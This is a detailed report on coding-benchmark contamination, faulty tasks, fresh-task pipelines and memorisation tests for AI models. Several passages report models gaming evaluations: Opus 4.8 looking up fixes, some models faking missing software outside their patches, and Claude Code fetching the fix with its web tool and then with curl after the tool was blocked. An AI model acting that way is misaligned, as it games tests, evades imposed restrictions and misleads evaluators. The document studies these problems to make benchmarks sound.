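Sometimes the model can read the answer during the test. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises SWE-Bench+, a study in which Aleithan and colleagues checked 251 successful patches that GPT-4 had produced for SWE-bench. For 32.67% of these patches, the issue text contained the complete solution. The share among all the benchmark's tasks may differ, and GPT-4 might have solved some of these tasks without the help. Every model sees the same issue text, so these solutions mainly make the benchmark easier and hide differences in skill.

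Answers in the test environment are more likely to change the ranking, because some models look for them more often than others. A repository normally includes its history of changes, which contains the fix unless the benchmark's creators remove the later changes. CAIS reports that the original set-up for SWE-Bench Pro left the full history visible. Models with internet access can also find the fix on the project's public page.

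In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the coding-tool company Cursor measured the effect. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and concluded that the model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. Cursor then removed the project history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The unrestricted setup had therefore overstated the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 by more than 13 points.

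The drop is much smaller than 63% of the successes because Opus 4.8 could solve many of the tasks it had looked up without help. Dan and colleagues found the same pattern in another leading model, which had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Blocking access stops a model from finding the answer during the test but does not remove what it learned in training. Even in Cursor's closed environment, Opus 4.8 passed about 534 tasks, which must include at least 52 of those that OpenAI's engineers considered broken.

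### An audit procedure

In Dan and colleagues' audit, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. The following procedure combines the most useful checks from the published audits.

1. Audit every task if possible. Otherwise, take a random sample and add tasks that any of the compared models failed. Failed attempts are worth reading, since they led Dan and colleagues to 39 suspect tasks that a comparison of instructions and tests had missed. But the tester should read failures from all the models, so that repairs don't favour one of them.

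2. Run the tests several times on the gold patch, which should always pass, and on the unfixed code, which should always fail. Song lists a SWE-bench Verified task, astropy-7606, on which even the gold patch fails. The tester should also run the project's other tests, because *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that running only the test files changed in the pull request inflates scores. Tests that fail at random should not count.

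3. Read the issue and the tests before looking at the gold patch. List everything the tests require and mark each item as stated in the issue, settled by the project's conventions, or left open. Aggarwal and Hu ask whether every correct fix by competent developers who know the project would pass. The tester should also look for contradictions and for solutions in the issue text. Language models can do the first pass, preferably two from different developers. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of sound tasks, compared with 4% when Claude also had to agree.

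4. Confirm each suspected fault by running code. To show that a test is too strict, write a correct fix that differs in the disputed detail and check that the test rejects it. To show that a test checks too little, write an incomplete fix and check that it passes. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applied this rule to a training set of 2,265 tasks. On 374 of them, mostly cases where two families of models disagreed or were unsure, each family reviewed the other's trial fix and the two debated the result. That cleared 171 tasks.

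5. Where possible, repair a task by adding the missing requirement to its instructions and leaving the tests alone. If the instructions for pylint-4551 named `get_annotation`, a model that remembered the name would no longer have an advantage. Loosening a test is riskier. One of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would accept a wrong file path as long as it contained the word "pylint". An engineer who has seen neither the original task nor the gold patch should then solve the repaired version. Many repairs fail such checks, and in the audit of the training set only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded. A tester should remove a task if the missing requirement would give away the solution.

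6. Remove later changes from the project's history and block internet access except to the model itself. Save the model's patch and test it in a fresh copy of the environment. Dan and colleagues found that some models had faked missing software outside their patches, which let them pass in the original environment but not in a fresh one. The tester should also read a sample of the models' transcripts for signs that they looked up the answer.

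7. Score every model again on the same repaired set, and keep the verdict and evidence for each task. It is also worth scoring the models separately on the faulty tasks before repair. If one model leads there but not on the sound tasks, it may have remembered the original fixes, and the tester can check this with the recall tests described earlier.

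## Collecting fresh tasks on a schedule

Newer models may have seen an old task, even if it has since been repaired. A rolling benchmark adds new dated tasks on a schedule and scores models on those from a chosen period, called a window. LiveCodeBench does this with contest problems, but repository tasks take more work because each one needs a runnable copy of the project. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) report in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that building environments by hand for SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks, took over 200 hours, and that 68 annotators took about a year to create the 1,632 tasks in Multi-SWE-bench.

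That pace is too slow for updating a benchmark every month, so three projects have automated the work. They are SWE-rebench from the cloud company Nebius, SWE-bench-Live from Microsoft, and SWE-MERA, which MERA describes as a collaboration between MWS AI, Sber and ITMO University in Russia.

### From merged fix to published task

For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) downloaded about 450,000 pull requests that had resolved a GitHub issue, from more than 30,000 projects written mainly in Python. They kept a pull request if the project had merged it and it resolved only one issue, changed between 1 and 15 files, and changed both the code and the tests. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the rest became the gold patch.

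For example, an issue in a project called typedflow is about a new syntax that doesn't accept arguments correctly. The gold patch replaces one assignment with a loop that registers each argument separately. The hidden test has one new line, which checks that the `life` of a cache table equals 1.

Next, the pipeline has to install the project as it was before the fix. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) describes this as the most laborious step and the main target of automation. For SWE-rebench, a language model read files such as the README and wrote up to three installation recipes, then used the error messages to correct any that failed. It produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the projects. In a trial on 18 SWE-bench tasks, writing three recipes per task produced a working one for eight tasks, and writing ten increased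 that to only nine.

SWE-bench-Live uses an agent to set up each project. The agent enters commands, reads the errors and tries again until the project's own tests run. Old code often breaks when installed with the newest versions of its libraries, so SWE-bench-Live sends the installer's requests through a server that offers only versions released before the task's date.

The pipeline then runs the hidden tests before and after applying the gold patch, as SWE-bench did. SWE-rebench also rejects a task if the gold patch breaks a test that passed before. SWE-bench-Live repeats these runs and drops any task with inconsistent results.

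A task can pass these checks and still be unfair, so two of the projects also filter for quality. *SWE-MERA* (Adamenko, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score each task from 1 to 10 on whether the task is correct, whether its tests are correct and whether the tests are complete, then removes the lowest-scoring quarter on each of the three. SWE-rebench's first benchmark left out tasks whose tests initially failed because a name or import was missing, a rule that would exclude the pylint task described earlier. It also left out tasks whose fix changed more than three files.

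Finally, the pipeline records the dates of the issue and the pull request, and publishes the task with its environment. The issue's date is safer for judging whether a model could have seen the solution in training, because people may discuss a solution in the issue long before anyone merges it.

Two of the papers report how many candidates survived each stage:

| Stage | SWE-rebench, issues up to April 2025 | SWE-MERA, January–May 2025 |
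|---|---|---|
| Pull requests linked to issues | about 450,000 | about 55,000 |
| Suitable changes to code and tests | about 153,400 | about 30,000 |
| Project builds | not reported | about 9,000 |
| Tests behave as required | 21,336 | about 1,600 |
| Quality filter | labels added, none removed | 528 |

SWE-MERA's pipeline kept about 1% of its candidates. For their first benchmark, Badertdinov and colleagues chose 294 tasks from 2025 out of the 21,336 in SWE-rebench. For SWE-bench-Live, Zhang and colleagues report only that they started with 2,609 suitable projects and ended with 1,319 tasks from 93 of them. All three benchmarks take their tasks from projects that software can install without human help, and these projects may not be typical of the code that a buyer wants a model to work on.

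### Three projects compared

| | SWE-rebench | SWE-bench-Live | SWE-MERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Python projects with permissive licences | Python projects with over 1,000 stars | Python projects with at least 10 stars and 10 forks |
| Size | 860 leaderboard tasks (June 2026) | 1,890 tasks (2025) | 728 tasks (2025) |
| Planned updates | monthly, then larger batches | monthly | monthly or quarterly |
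| Harness | one, run by the maintainers | three in the paper | Aider in the paper; users may submit results from others |
| Quality control | automatic filters, trial runs, manual checks | repeated test runs | language-model scores |

Of the three, SWE-rebench has the most recently updated main task set. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports a batch of 110 new Python tasks covering March, April and part of May 2026, and a move away from small monthly sets. On 25 June 2026, Andriushchenko published 860 tasks in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* (2026) and said that monthly sets were still being added.

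SWE-bench-Live grew quickly at first. Its project page (2025) lists 1,565 tasks from 164 projects in June 2025, and the abstract of the conference version, *SWE-Bench Goes Live!* (2025), gives 1,890 tasks from 223 projects. More recent activity seems to be outside the original Python set. A SWE-bench-Live data page shows updates in about March 2026 to a multi-language set and a Windows set, but not to the Python one. The code repository for Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live* has a news item dated 08/03/2026, probably 8 March.

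SWE-MERA's published results cover tasks from September 2024 to June 2025. Neither the paper nor the launch notice mentions a later update, so it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the benchmark.

### One harness and five runs

The three projects also differ in how they run the models. SWE-rebench's maintainers run every model themselves in the same simple harness. The model writes its reasoning and a command, reads the result, and repeats until it submits a patch. All models get the same instructions and up to 128,000 tokens of context, and each runs with the settings its developers recommend.

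The maintainers also list some commercial coding tools for reference. On the February 2026 leaderboard from SWE-rebench (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of tasks in the common harness and 58.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. The score in Claude Code may be lower because such tools sometimes stop to ask a question, which can end an automated run without a patch.

Each model attempts every task five times. The main score is the average success rate, but the leaderboard also shows how many tasks the model solved at least once. In February, Opus 4.6 solved 40 of the 57 tasks at least once and 34 every time. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 42 at least once but only 24 every time. A single run could easily have given DeepSeek an unusually good or bad result.

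The leaderboard marks a result in red if the window includes tasks created before the model's release. GPT-5.4's version date is 5 March 2026, so by this rule it could have been trained on all of February's tasks, while GPT-5.2, from December 2025, could not. Jain and colleagues use the same cautious rule when a developer gives no training cutoff.

The next table shows results for seven models in two windows. The January scores come from AI-Radar (2026), except Kimi K2.5's, which comes from the leaderboard. The February window ran from 1 February to 1 March and had 57 tasks from 46 projects.

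| Model | January 2026, 48 tasks | February 2026, 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% |

Every model gained at least 13 points between January and February, so the test must have become easier. The tasks were different, and the maintainers had also changed the harness. They removed an 80-step limit, dropped worked examples from the instructions, and began to supply the names of functions that some hidden tests call. Supplying the names is a sensible fix for overly strict tests, but it means that scores from the two months aren't comparable.

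The gains were also uneven. Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by 5.9 points in January and trailed it by 1.1 in February. The harness changes may have helped K2.5 more, or the new tasks may have suited it better.

### Lower scores than on SWE-bench Verified

Both SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live launched with evidence that models do worse on fresh tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven openly available models on SWE-bench Verified and on their own tasks from March and April 2025:

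| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Badertdinov and colleagues conclude that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The general fall in scores on the new tasks is weak evidence for this, because people had screened SWE-bench Verified for faults but nobody had screened the new tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect tasks can lower scores.

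Changes in the models' ranking matter more for a fair comparison. The newer version of DeepSeek-V3 led the older one by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but scored slightly lower on fresh tasks, which would be expected if its training data had included more of the old benchmark. But the published percentages imply that the new window had only 105 tasks, so the reversal could also be due to chance.

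Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, an open-source harness, with the same settings on both benchmarks. It solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live, and they interpret the gap as a sign of possible overfitting to SWE-bench. However, the new tasks also require larger changes, with gold patches averaging 103 lines, compared with 33 in the original SWE-bench. On SWE-bench-Live, Claude solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% when the fix exceeded 100 lines or touched three or more files.

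Unfamiliar projects don't explain much of the gap, since Claude solved only 23% of the new tasks from eight of SWE-bench's own projects. Its success rate also stayed fairly level across tasks from early 2024 to early 2025, even though it came out in February 2025 and may have trained on many of the 2024 fixes. The gap could exist because the two benchmarks chose their tasks differently. A better test would collect old and new tasks with the same pipeline and compare the scores. Someone could do this with SWE-rebench's full dataset, which goes back to at least 2019.

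SWE-MERA comes closer to that design. Adamenko and colleagues compared ten models on tasks from 2024 and 2025, collected in the same way. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a smaller model trained on an earlier R1's output seemed to do better on the 2024 tasks, while the other eight did not. Harder tasks in 2025 should have affected all ten, so this pattern fits exposure better than the Verified comparisons do. But only about 200 tasks seem to be from 2024, and Adamenko and colleagues don't establish the cause.

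All of these models are now old. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard with 97.0%, four tasks ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, so the benchmark is saturated.

### Faulty tasks that pass the filters

Automation saves labour but misses many of the faults that human auditors look for. For SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on over 3,800 examples labelled during the screening of SWE-bench Verified, then checked it on 413 others. Its labels for the tests were correct 67% of the time, compared with 56% if every task had been given the more common label. Its labels for whether the issue was clear were correct 79% of the time, slightly worse than the 80% from giving every issue the same label.

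One task that made it into SWE-rebench already contained the fix. A user of scikit-rf, a Python library, noticed that a plotting function checked `x` where it should have checked `y`. The user included the corrected lines in the issue and asked, "Am I right?" GPT-4.1 found the function and pasted in the correction. The task tests whether a model can find and edit a file, but hardly tests whether it can diagnose a bug.

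SWE-MERA's filter has a different weakness. It always removes the quarter of tasks that rank lowest on each score, even if they are sound, and in a bad month it keeps faulty tasks that rank above the cutoffs.

SWE-rebench has added human checks since its first release. According to Badertdinov's conference talk *SWE-rebench* (2026), the team now collects 10% more tasks than it needs, because models' attempts reveal faults that the filters miss, and people then check the final set. The checks have caught tests that demand an exact error message and tests that depend on an outside website. In one batch, some environments had their clocks set to the 1970s, which broke every test that depended on the date.

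Fresh tasks also don't stop a model from looking up the answer, because the fix is already public when the model attempts the task. In one run, Claude Code found the fix in the project's later history, which the team had failed to remove. After the team deleted that history, Claude Code used its web tool to fetch the GitHub discussion. When the team blocked the tool, Claude Code used the command-line program `curl` instead. A fresh benchmark therefore needs the same restrictions on history and internet access as an old one.

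### Small windows and familiar projects

A monthly window has few tasks. SWE-rebench's leaderboard had 57 in February 2026, so each was worth 1.75 points, and the 5.3-point gap between first and tenth place was three tasks. The leaderboard gives Opus 4.6's score an error of 0.66 points, but this covers only the variation between its five runs, not the choice of tasks, which a later section discusses. The move to larger batches should help, though users will wait longer for results.

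The mix of projects can also change from month to month. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often solved more than 20% of SWE-bench-Live's tasks in small projects but rarely more than 5% in projects with over 500 files. A month with many fixes from one large project could therefore lower every model's score. SWE-bench-Live is vulnerable to this because five of its original 93 projects supplied 444 of the 1,319 tasks. SWE-rebench spreads its tasks more widely.

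Models that know famous projects well may still have an advantage on new issues from those projects. In SWE-bench-Live, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22.96% of tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the rest, even though the SWE-bench projects contain about three times as much code on average, which should have made their tasks harder. This suggests an advantage, but the difference has a standard error of about three points. In Liang and colleagues' file-naming test, described earlier, models had little advantage on new issues from SWE-bench's projects. Testers can check for this effect by scoring famous and little-known projects separately and seeing whether the models' ranking changes.

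### Choosing a window that is clean for every model

Developers may start training on fresh tasks soon after the tasks are published. SWE-rebench's full dataset, which included the first 294 benchmark tasks, was explicitly meant for training as well as testing. Badertdinov reports that leading laboratories have trained on it.

Suppose a tester wants to compare two models at the end of November 2026, using a benchmark that adds 50 tasks a month. The January model was released on 1 January 2026 and has a stated training cutoff of the end of September 2025. The September model was released on 1 September 2026 and has a stated cutoff of the end of May 2026.

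| Tasks created in 2026 | Number | January model | September model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | 250 | clean | may have seen them |
| June–August | 150 | clean | clean if its stated cutoff is right |
| September–November | 150 | clean | clean |

In June, the tester could fairly score the January model on all 250 tasks from January to May. Those tasks are no longer fair once the September model joins the comparison. The January model's old score can't be fairly compared with the September model's score on newer tasks, because the newer tasks may be easier or harder.

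If the tester trusts the September model's stated cutoff, both models should instead attempt the same 300 tasks from June onwards. If not, the 150 tasks from September onwards are the safe choice. The tester could also report both results. If the September model's lead is much larger on the June–August tasks than on the later ones, its real cutoff may be later than the stated one.

When comparing more than two models, the window has to start after the latest cutoff among them. If the benchmark adds r suitable tasks a month and m months have passed since that cutoff, about r × m tasks are fair to all the models. At 50 tasks a month, a tester who wants 200 has to wait until four months after the cutoff. Under the stricter release-date rule, a new model has no clean tasks on launch day, when people most want to know how good it is. The tester can publish an early result with a warning and replace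 it when enough new tasks are available.

Testers also need to rerun older models on each new window of tasks, but leaderboards often stop doing this. Only 34 of the 97 entries on SWE-rebench's leaderboard had scores for February 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were not among them. To compare a new model with either of these, a tester has to run the older model on the new tasks while its developer still offers it.

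Cost is a smaller obstacle. The leaderboard lists $1.12 per task for Opus 4.6, so if that covers one attempt, five runs on 150 tasks would cost about $840. Old windows are still useful for comparing older models, as long as every model compared finished training before the window began.

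## Making variants of short programming problems

There may be no fresh tasks when a new model launches, but testers can alter old ones immediately. The old task is called the seed problem. A variant changes the seed's wording, names, code or parameters and has a known correct answer. A model that remembers the seed may do worse on a variant of the same difficulty, while a model that works out its answers should do about equally well on both.

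### Four kinds of variant

Before making variants, the tester has to know what each change does to the reference solution, the tests and the difficulty.

| What changes | Example | Do the old solution and tests still work? | Can the difficulty change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and wording | A string to split into words becomes a blog post | Yes, if the function's name, inputs and outputs stay the same | Yes, if the text becomes longer or vaguer |
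| Code that the model has to read | `5` becomes `7 - 2` | Yes, because the program behaves the same | Yes, because there is more to follow |
| Parameters | "From index 1 to index 8" becomes "from index 100 to index 200" | Only after the tester puts in the new values | Usually a little, sometimes a lot |
| The task itself | Counting all vowels becomes counting only lower-case ones | No, it needs a new solution and new expected outputs | Yes, often a lot |

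Most published variants start from HumanEval or MBPP, on which current models score above 90%, according to *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026). *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes the extended versions of both benchmarks as "legacy anchors", useful only for comparison with earlier work. Most of the scores below come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how current models perform. The methods still apply, but a tester would need to start from harder problems.

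### New stories for old problems

Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, treat a programming problem as an algorithm wrapped in a story and change only the story. Their software prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four steps:

1. **Propose a scenario.** The model receives examples such as banking, healthcare and education, and suggests more until there are 50.
2. **Assign contexts.** The software picks a scenario at random and works out each input's type from the values in the seed's tests. The model then gives each input a meaning within the scenario.
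3. **Rewrite.** The model rewrites the problem to fit the scenario in one to three sentences, without changing its constraints or the way to solve it.
4. **Validate.** The model answers two questions: whether the old and new descriptions mean the same, and whether the old reference solution solves the new problem. Unless both answers are yes, the software starts again.

One seed problem is to write a function that splits a string of words, separated by commas or spaces, and returns them in an array. The software selected a recommendation system as the scenario and a user's blog post as the input. In the variant, a developer has to split the post into words so that the system can suggest connections and events. The seed's solution works unchanged for the variant. But the variant doesn't mention an array, and its wording requires the code to preserve "each distinct word", which a careful reader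 could take as an instruction to drop repeated words.

Chen and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that 95% of the variants from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with their seed problems, compared with 83% from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the 95% rate, about eight of HumanEval's 164 problems would have a faulty variant.

One experiment tested whether variants cancel out the effect of a leak by training three small models on different shares of a benchmark's problems, from none to all. Scores on the leaked benchmark generally rose with the share leaked, but scores on the variants did not. The table shows how often two of the models solved a problem at least once in three attempts. On the variants, each attempt used a different version of the problem.

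| Model | Original problems, before leak | Original problems, after leak | Variants, before leak | Variants, after leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 82% | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 88% | 31% | 24% |

Testing on the variants removed the inflation but didn't recover the models' original scores. Both models did worse on the variants after the leak than before it, perhaps because such narrow training had damaged their general ability.

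Chen and colleagues also ran models they had not contaminated. The abstract gives the number of models in the study as 18, but the text names 15. Models that did better on the seeds also did better on the variants, roughly along a straight line, and the deliberately contaminated models were far from that line. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell outside the 95% band around the line on both HumanEval and MBPP, so Chen and colleagues suspect contamination. If there were 15 clean models and the band held 95% of such models, at least one would fall outside it by chance about half the time. The same model is less likely to fall outside on both benchmarks by chance.

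They then generated ten complete sets of variants and scored models on each. The scores varied little from set to set, so one set is enough for a rough comparison. Stable scores don't show that the variants are fair, because wording that is always a little too vague would also produce them.

### Increasing the amount of rewording

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks, with five levels of change for each problem. For problems in plain English, a language model wrote paraphrases increasingly far from the original. For problems that contain code, the researchers renamed more and more variables. They measured sensitivity, the largest fall in performance between consecutive levels. The idea is that a model with a memorised answer fails abruptly as the text changes, while one that understands the problem gets worse gradually.

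StarCoder2's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems in its training data, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-generation benchmarks. The high value on APPS looks like memorisation, but StarCoder2 was also trained on CodeContests, and the study reports no similar peak there.

Djiré and colleagues had expected signs of leakage on two old and widely used benchmarks, but sensitivity was low on both, at 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J (bug repair) and below 0.1 on CVEFixes (security flaws). They suggest that the models may have learned to generalise from this material. They also give a less reassuring explanation, that training on many copies of an item may teach a model to recognise it despite small changes. Sensitivity will also be low when a model fails the original problem, whatever it has memorised, because its score can't fall much further.

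High sensitivity is ambiguous too, since a model may lack the knowledge to handle the new wording. The measure is also the largest of several noisy differences, each based on three answers per prompt, so it can be well above zero even if rewording has no effect. It is better suited to finding benchmarks that need closer examination than to ranking models.

### How often variants repeat

If a tester makes many variants of one seed, some will use the same scenario and contexts. DyCodeEval's settings give 50 scenarios with 50 sets of contexts each, or N = 2,500 combinations. If every combination is equally likely, the chance of at least one repeat among M variants is

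1 − (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (M − 1)/N).

For 60 variants, the chance that at least two match is 51.0%. It is this high because 60 variants form 1,770 pairs, any of which could match. The paper uses the approximation 1 − e^(−M(M−1)/2N), which gives 50.7%. It presents this as an upper limit, but the true chance is slightly higher.

A different calculation applies if a developer has trained on one published variant and the tester wants to avoid using it again. The chance that none of M later variants matches the first is

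(1 − 1/N)^M.

The chance of no match is 97.7% for 59 later variants and 36.8% for 2,500. Theorem 3.1 in the paper gives a lower limit of 1 − e^(−M/(N−1)) for this chance, but for 2,500 variants that limit is 63.2%, which is higher than the true chance. The limit rises towards 100% as M grows, while the true chance falls towards zero, so the theorem's limit is too high above about 1,730 variants. The paper's appendix has the correct formula, so the "1 −" in the theorem looks like a mistake.

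Repeats are unlikely even across a whole benchmark. If a tester publishes one variant of each HumanEval problem and later makes a second set, the expected number of problems with the same combination is 164/2,500, or 0.07. The rewriting step adds further variety. But a model could still benefit from the first set, because a problem about splitting text has the same solution when the story changes.

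### New parameters

*Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) uses problem templates with blanks for numbers or strings. In one template, the task is to sum the even integers in a list from index p₁ to p₂, inclusive. The tests and the reference solution contain the same blanks, so filling them with 1 and 8 produces a complete problem with matching tests. The software also runs the model's program and the reference solution on random inputs and compares the results.

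Turbulence has 6,000 problems, made from 60 templates with 100 sets of values each. Honarvar and colleagues gave each problem to five models five times, at two settings for output randomness. GPT-4 passed 82% to 85% of the time, GPT-3.5 about 61% and Cohere's Command about 6%.

On 21 of the 60 templates, GPT-4 at its default setting solved some versions but failed another in all five runs. CodeLlama-13B did this on 50. For example, CodeLlama-7B could write a function that adds the first 51 multiples of a given number, but when the task was to add the first 56, its function added only the multiples between 1 and 56.

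The researchers wrote the templates themselves and kept them offline until after the tests, so these failures are not evidence of contamination. They show that models can fail on small changes even when they have not memorised the original problem. Memorisation is a plausible cause if a model solves a public problem with its published numbers but fails with most other numbers, while failure with only a few may be ordinary unreliability.

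Changing a number in a problem can also change its difficulty. When GPT-4 was asked to count the subsets of size 54 in a set, it wrote code that lists them all, which takes too long for sets of more than about 60 elements. The same approach would work for subsets of size 2.

### New code with the same behaviour

Some benchmarks test whether a model can predict a program's output or translate the program into another language. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, rewrote such programs without changing what they do. They renamed variables, replaced constants with sums such as `7 - 2`, converted between `for` and `while` loops, and added conditions that make no difference.

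Renaming variables had little effect for most of the ten models, although in one program, changing `lists` to `var1` changed GPT-4o mini's answer from the correct list to a single integer. Rewriting constants had a much larger effect. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts a program's output, it lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 65.8% to 46.7% and GPT-4o mini's from 53.6% to 34.5%.

Combining changes also altered the order of three Qwen2.5-Coder models on CodeNet, where the task is to translate Python into Java:

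| Model size | Original programs | Loops, constants and names changed | Conditions, constants and names changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 92.7% | 58.2% | 63.7% |
| 14 billion | 86.3% | 58.9% | 69.9% |
| 7 billion | 84.1% | 40.7% | 73.6% |

Guan and colleagues suggest that contamination may have distorted the original order. The evidence for this is weak because, as with Cao and colleagues' loop changes, the new scores cover only programs that could be changed, while the original score seems to cover all 200. The percentages imply that 56 programs remained for the first combination and 93 for the second. On the 56, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the largest one by two attempts out of 280. The reversal on the 93 is larger, almost ten points between the smallest and largest models, but the standard error of that difference is about seven points, assuming the two scores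 are independent.

Guan and colleagues also trained a small model on CRUXEval, which roughly tripled its score on that benchmark. Its score on programs with changed loops, constants and names stayed almost the same, so those changes removed most of the benefit of memorisation.

More recent models also do worse on some altered code. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released between June and December 2025, some at two reasoning settings, on security puzzles that require extracting a secret from a program. The models solved 98.0% of the originals and 97.3% after renaming. When the researchers renamed everything and added useless loops, conditions, functions and comments, success fell to 55.7%. Across all the altered puzzles, 97.9% of failures occurred because the model reached its text limit before finding the answer. The models had more code to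 search, which could lower their scores even if they had never seen the originals.

### New tasks based on old ones

Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, had GPT-4 turn HumanEval problems into new ones. The result, EvoEval, has 828 problems of seven types. Two types only reword the seed. The other five change the task, as in these variants of a problem about counting the vowels in a string:

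| Type | Example | Average relative change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Count vowels from a custom list as well | −58.7% |
| Creative | Create an alias using vowels and consonants | −50.2% |
| Subtle | Count only lower-case vowels | −5.0% |
| Combine | Return the vowels in planets' names, ordered by orbit | −78.1% |
| Tool use | Count each vowel, with a helper function supplied | −4.9% |

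GPT-4 also wrote the solutions and tests, and the researchers checked every problem by hand. The 51 models' scores fell by an average of 39.4% over the five types, with drops of 19.6% to 47.7% for individual models.

These figures compare 100 variants of each type with all 164 HumanEval problems, but the 100 seeds were easier than average. When Xia and colleagues compared the subtle variants with only their seeds, the fall was 24.0% instead of 5.0%. This fall is stronger evidence of memorisation than the falls on the difficult or combined problems, because a subtle change should leave the difficulty about the same. But a model that had never seen the seed could also fail by misreading a changed word.

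Several models ranked in a different order on the variants than on HumanEval. GPT-4 Turbo led GPT-4 by 83.5% to 82.3% on HumanEval and trailed it by 50% to 52% on the difficult problems, but each gap is only two problems. The gap between WizardCoder-1.1 and Phind-CodeLlama-2 changed more. WizardCoder led by 73.8% to 70.7% on HumanEval and by 48% to 22% on the difficult problems, but trailed by 20% to 25% on the combined ones.

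Phind may have fallen steeply on the difficult problems because it had memorised more of HumanEval, but Xia and colleagues offer another explanation. WizardCoder's training data included problems that a language model had made progressively harder. EvoEval's difficult set was made the same way, so WizardCoder had been trained on similar problems. A change in the models' order can therefore reflect a difference in skills or training style, without contamination.

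Rewording alone had much smaller effects. Models trained to follow instructions did 3.4% worse on longer descriptions and 4.0% worse on shorter ones, while models without that training did slightly better on both. Xia and colleagues suspect that the instruction-trained models had overfitted to HumanEval's wording. But they also prompted the two groups differently, and prompts can greatly affect the scores of models without instruction training. For that reason, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tried several prompt formats on each coding benchmark and reported the best score.

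### How to read a drop

The tester has to compare a model's drop from seed to variant with that of a model known to be unexposed, using the same difference-in-differences calculation as for training cutoffs. If O is a model's score on the original problems and V its score on the variants, then

extra drop = (O − V for the tested model) − (O − V for the unexposed model).

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the leaked copy of Llama-3.2-3B fell 64 points, from 88% to 24%, while the unleaked copy fell four. The 60-point difference is far too large to blame on harder wording. Among the models they did not train, CodeLlama-13B fell 11 points and CodeLlama-7B fell five. Memorisation could explain the six-point difference, but nobody has shown that CodeLlama-7B had no exposure to the original problems.

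A six-point difference could also be due to chance. If two models each attempt 164 seeds and one variant of each, and a fifth of each model's results change between seed and variant, the standard error of each model's drop in score is about 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference between the two drops is about five points. Extra variants of each seed, like extra runs of each task, don't make up for having few seeds.

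Subtracting one model's drop from the other's works best when the two models have similar scores, because a strong model and a weak one may lose different amounts on the same harder test. To account for this, *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) runs a group of reference models on both versions and fits a curve that predicts the original score from the variant score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the variants and 72% on the originals. Reference models that score 60% on the variants score only about 37% on the originals, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The plain drop is only 12 points because the originals were harder than the variants.

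Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models and tested the method on mathematics, science and general questions, not on code. The reference models don't all have to be clean. If some are contaminated, the method is more likely to miss contamination in the tested model than to detect it where there is none. But if all of them are equally contaminated, the method won't detect any contamination.

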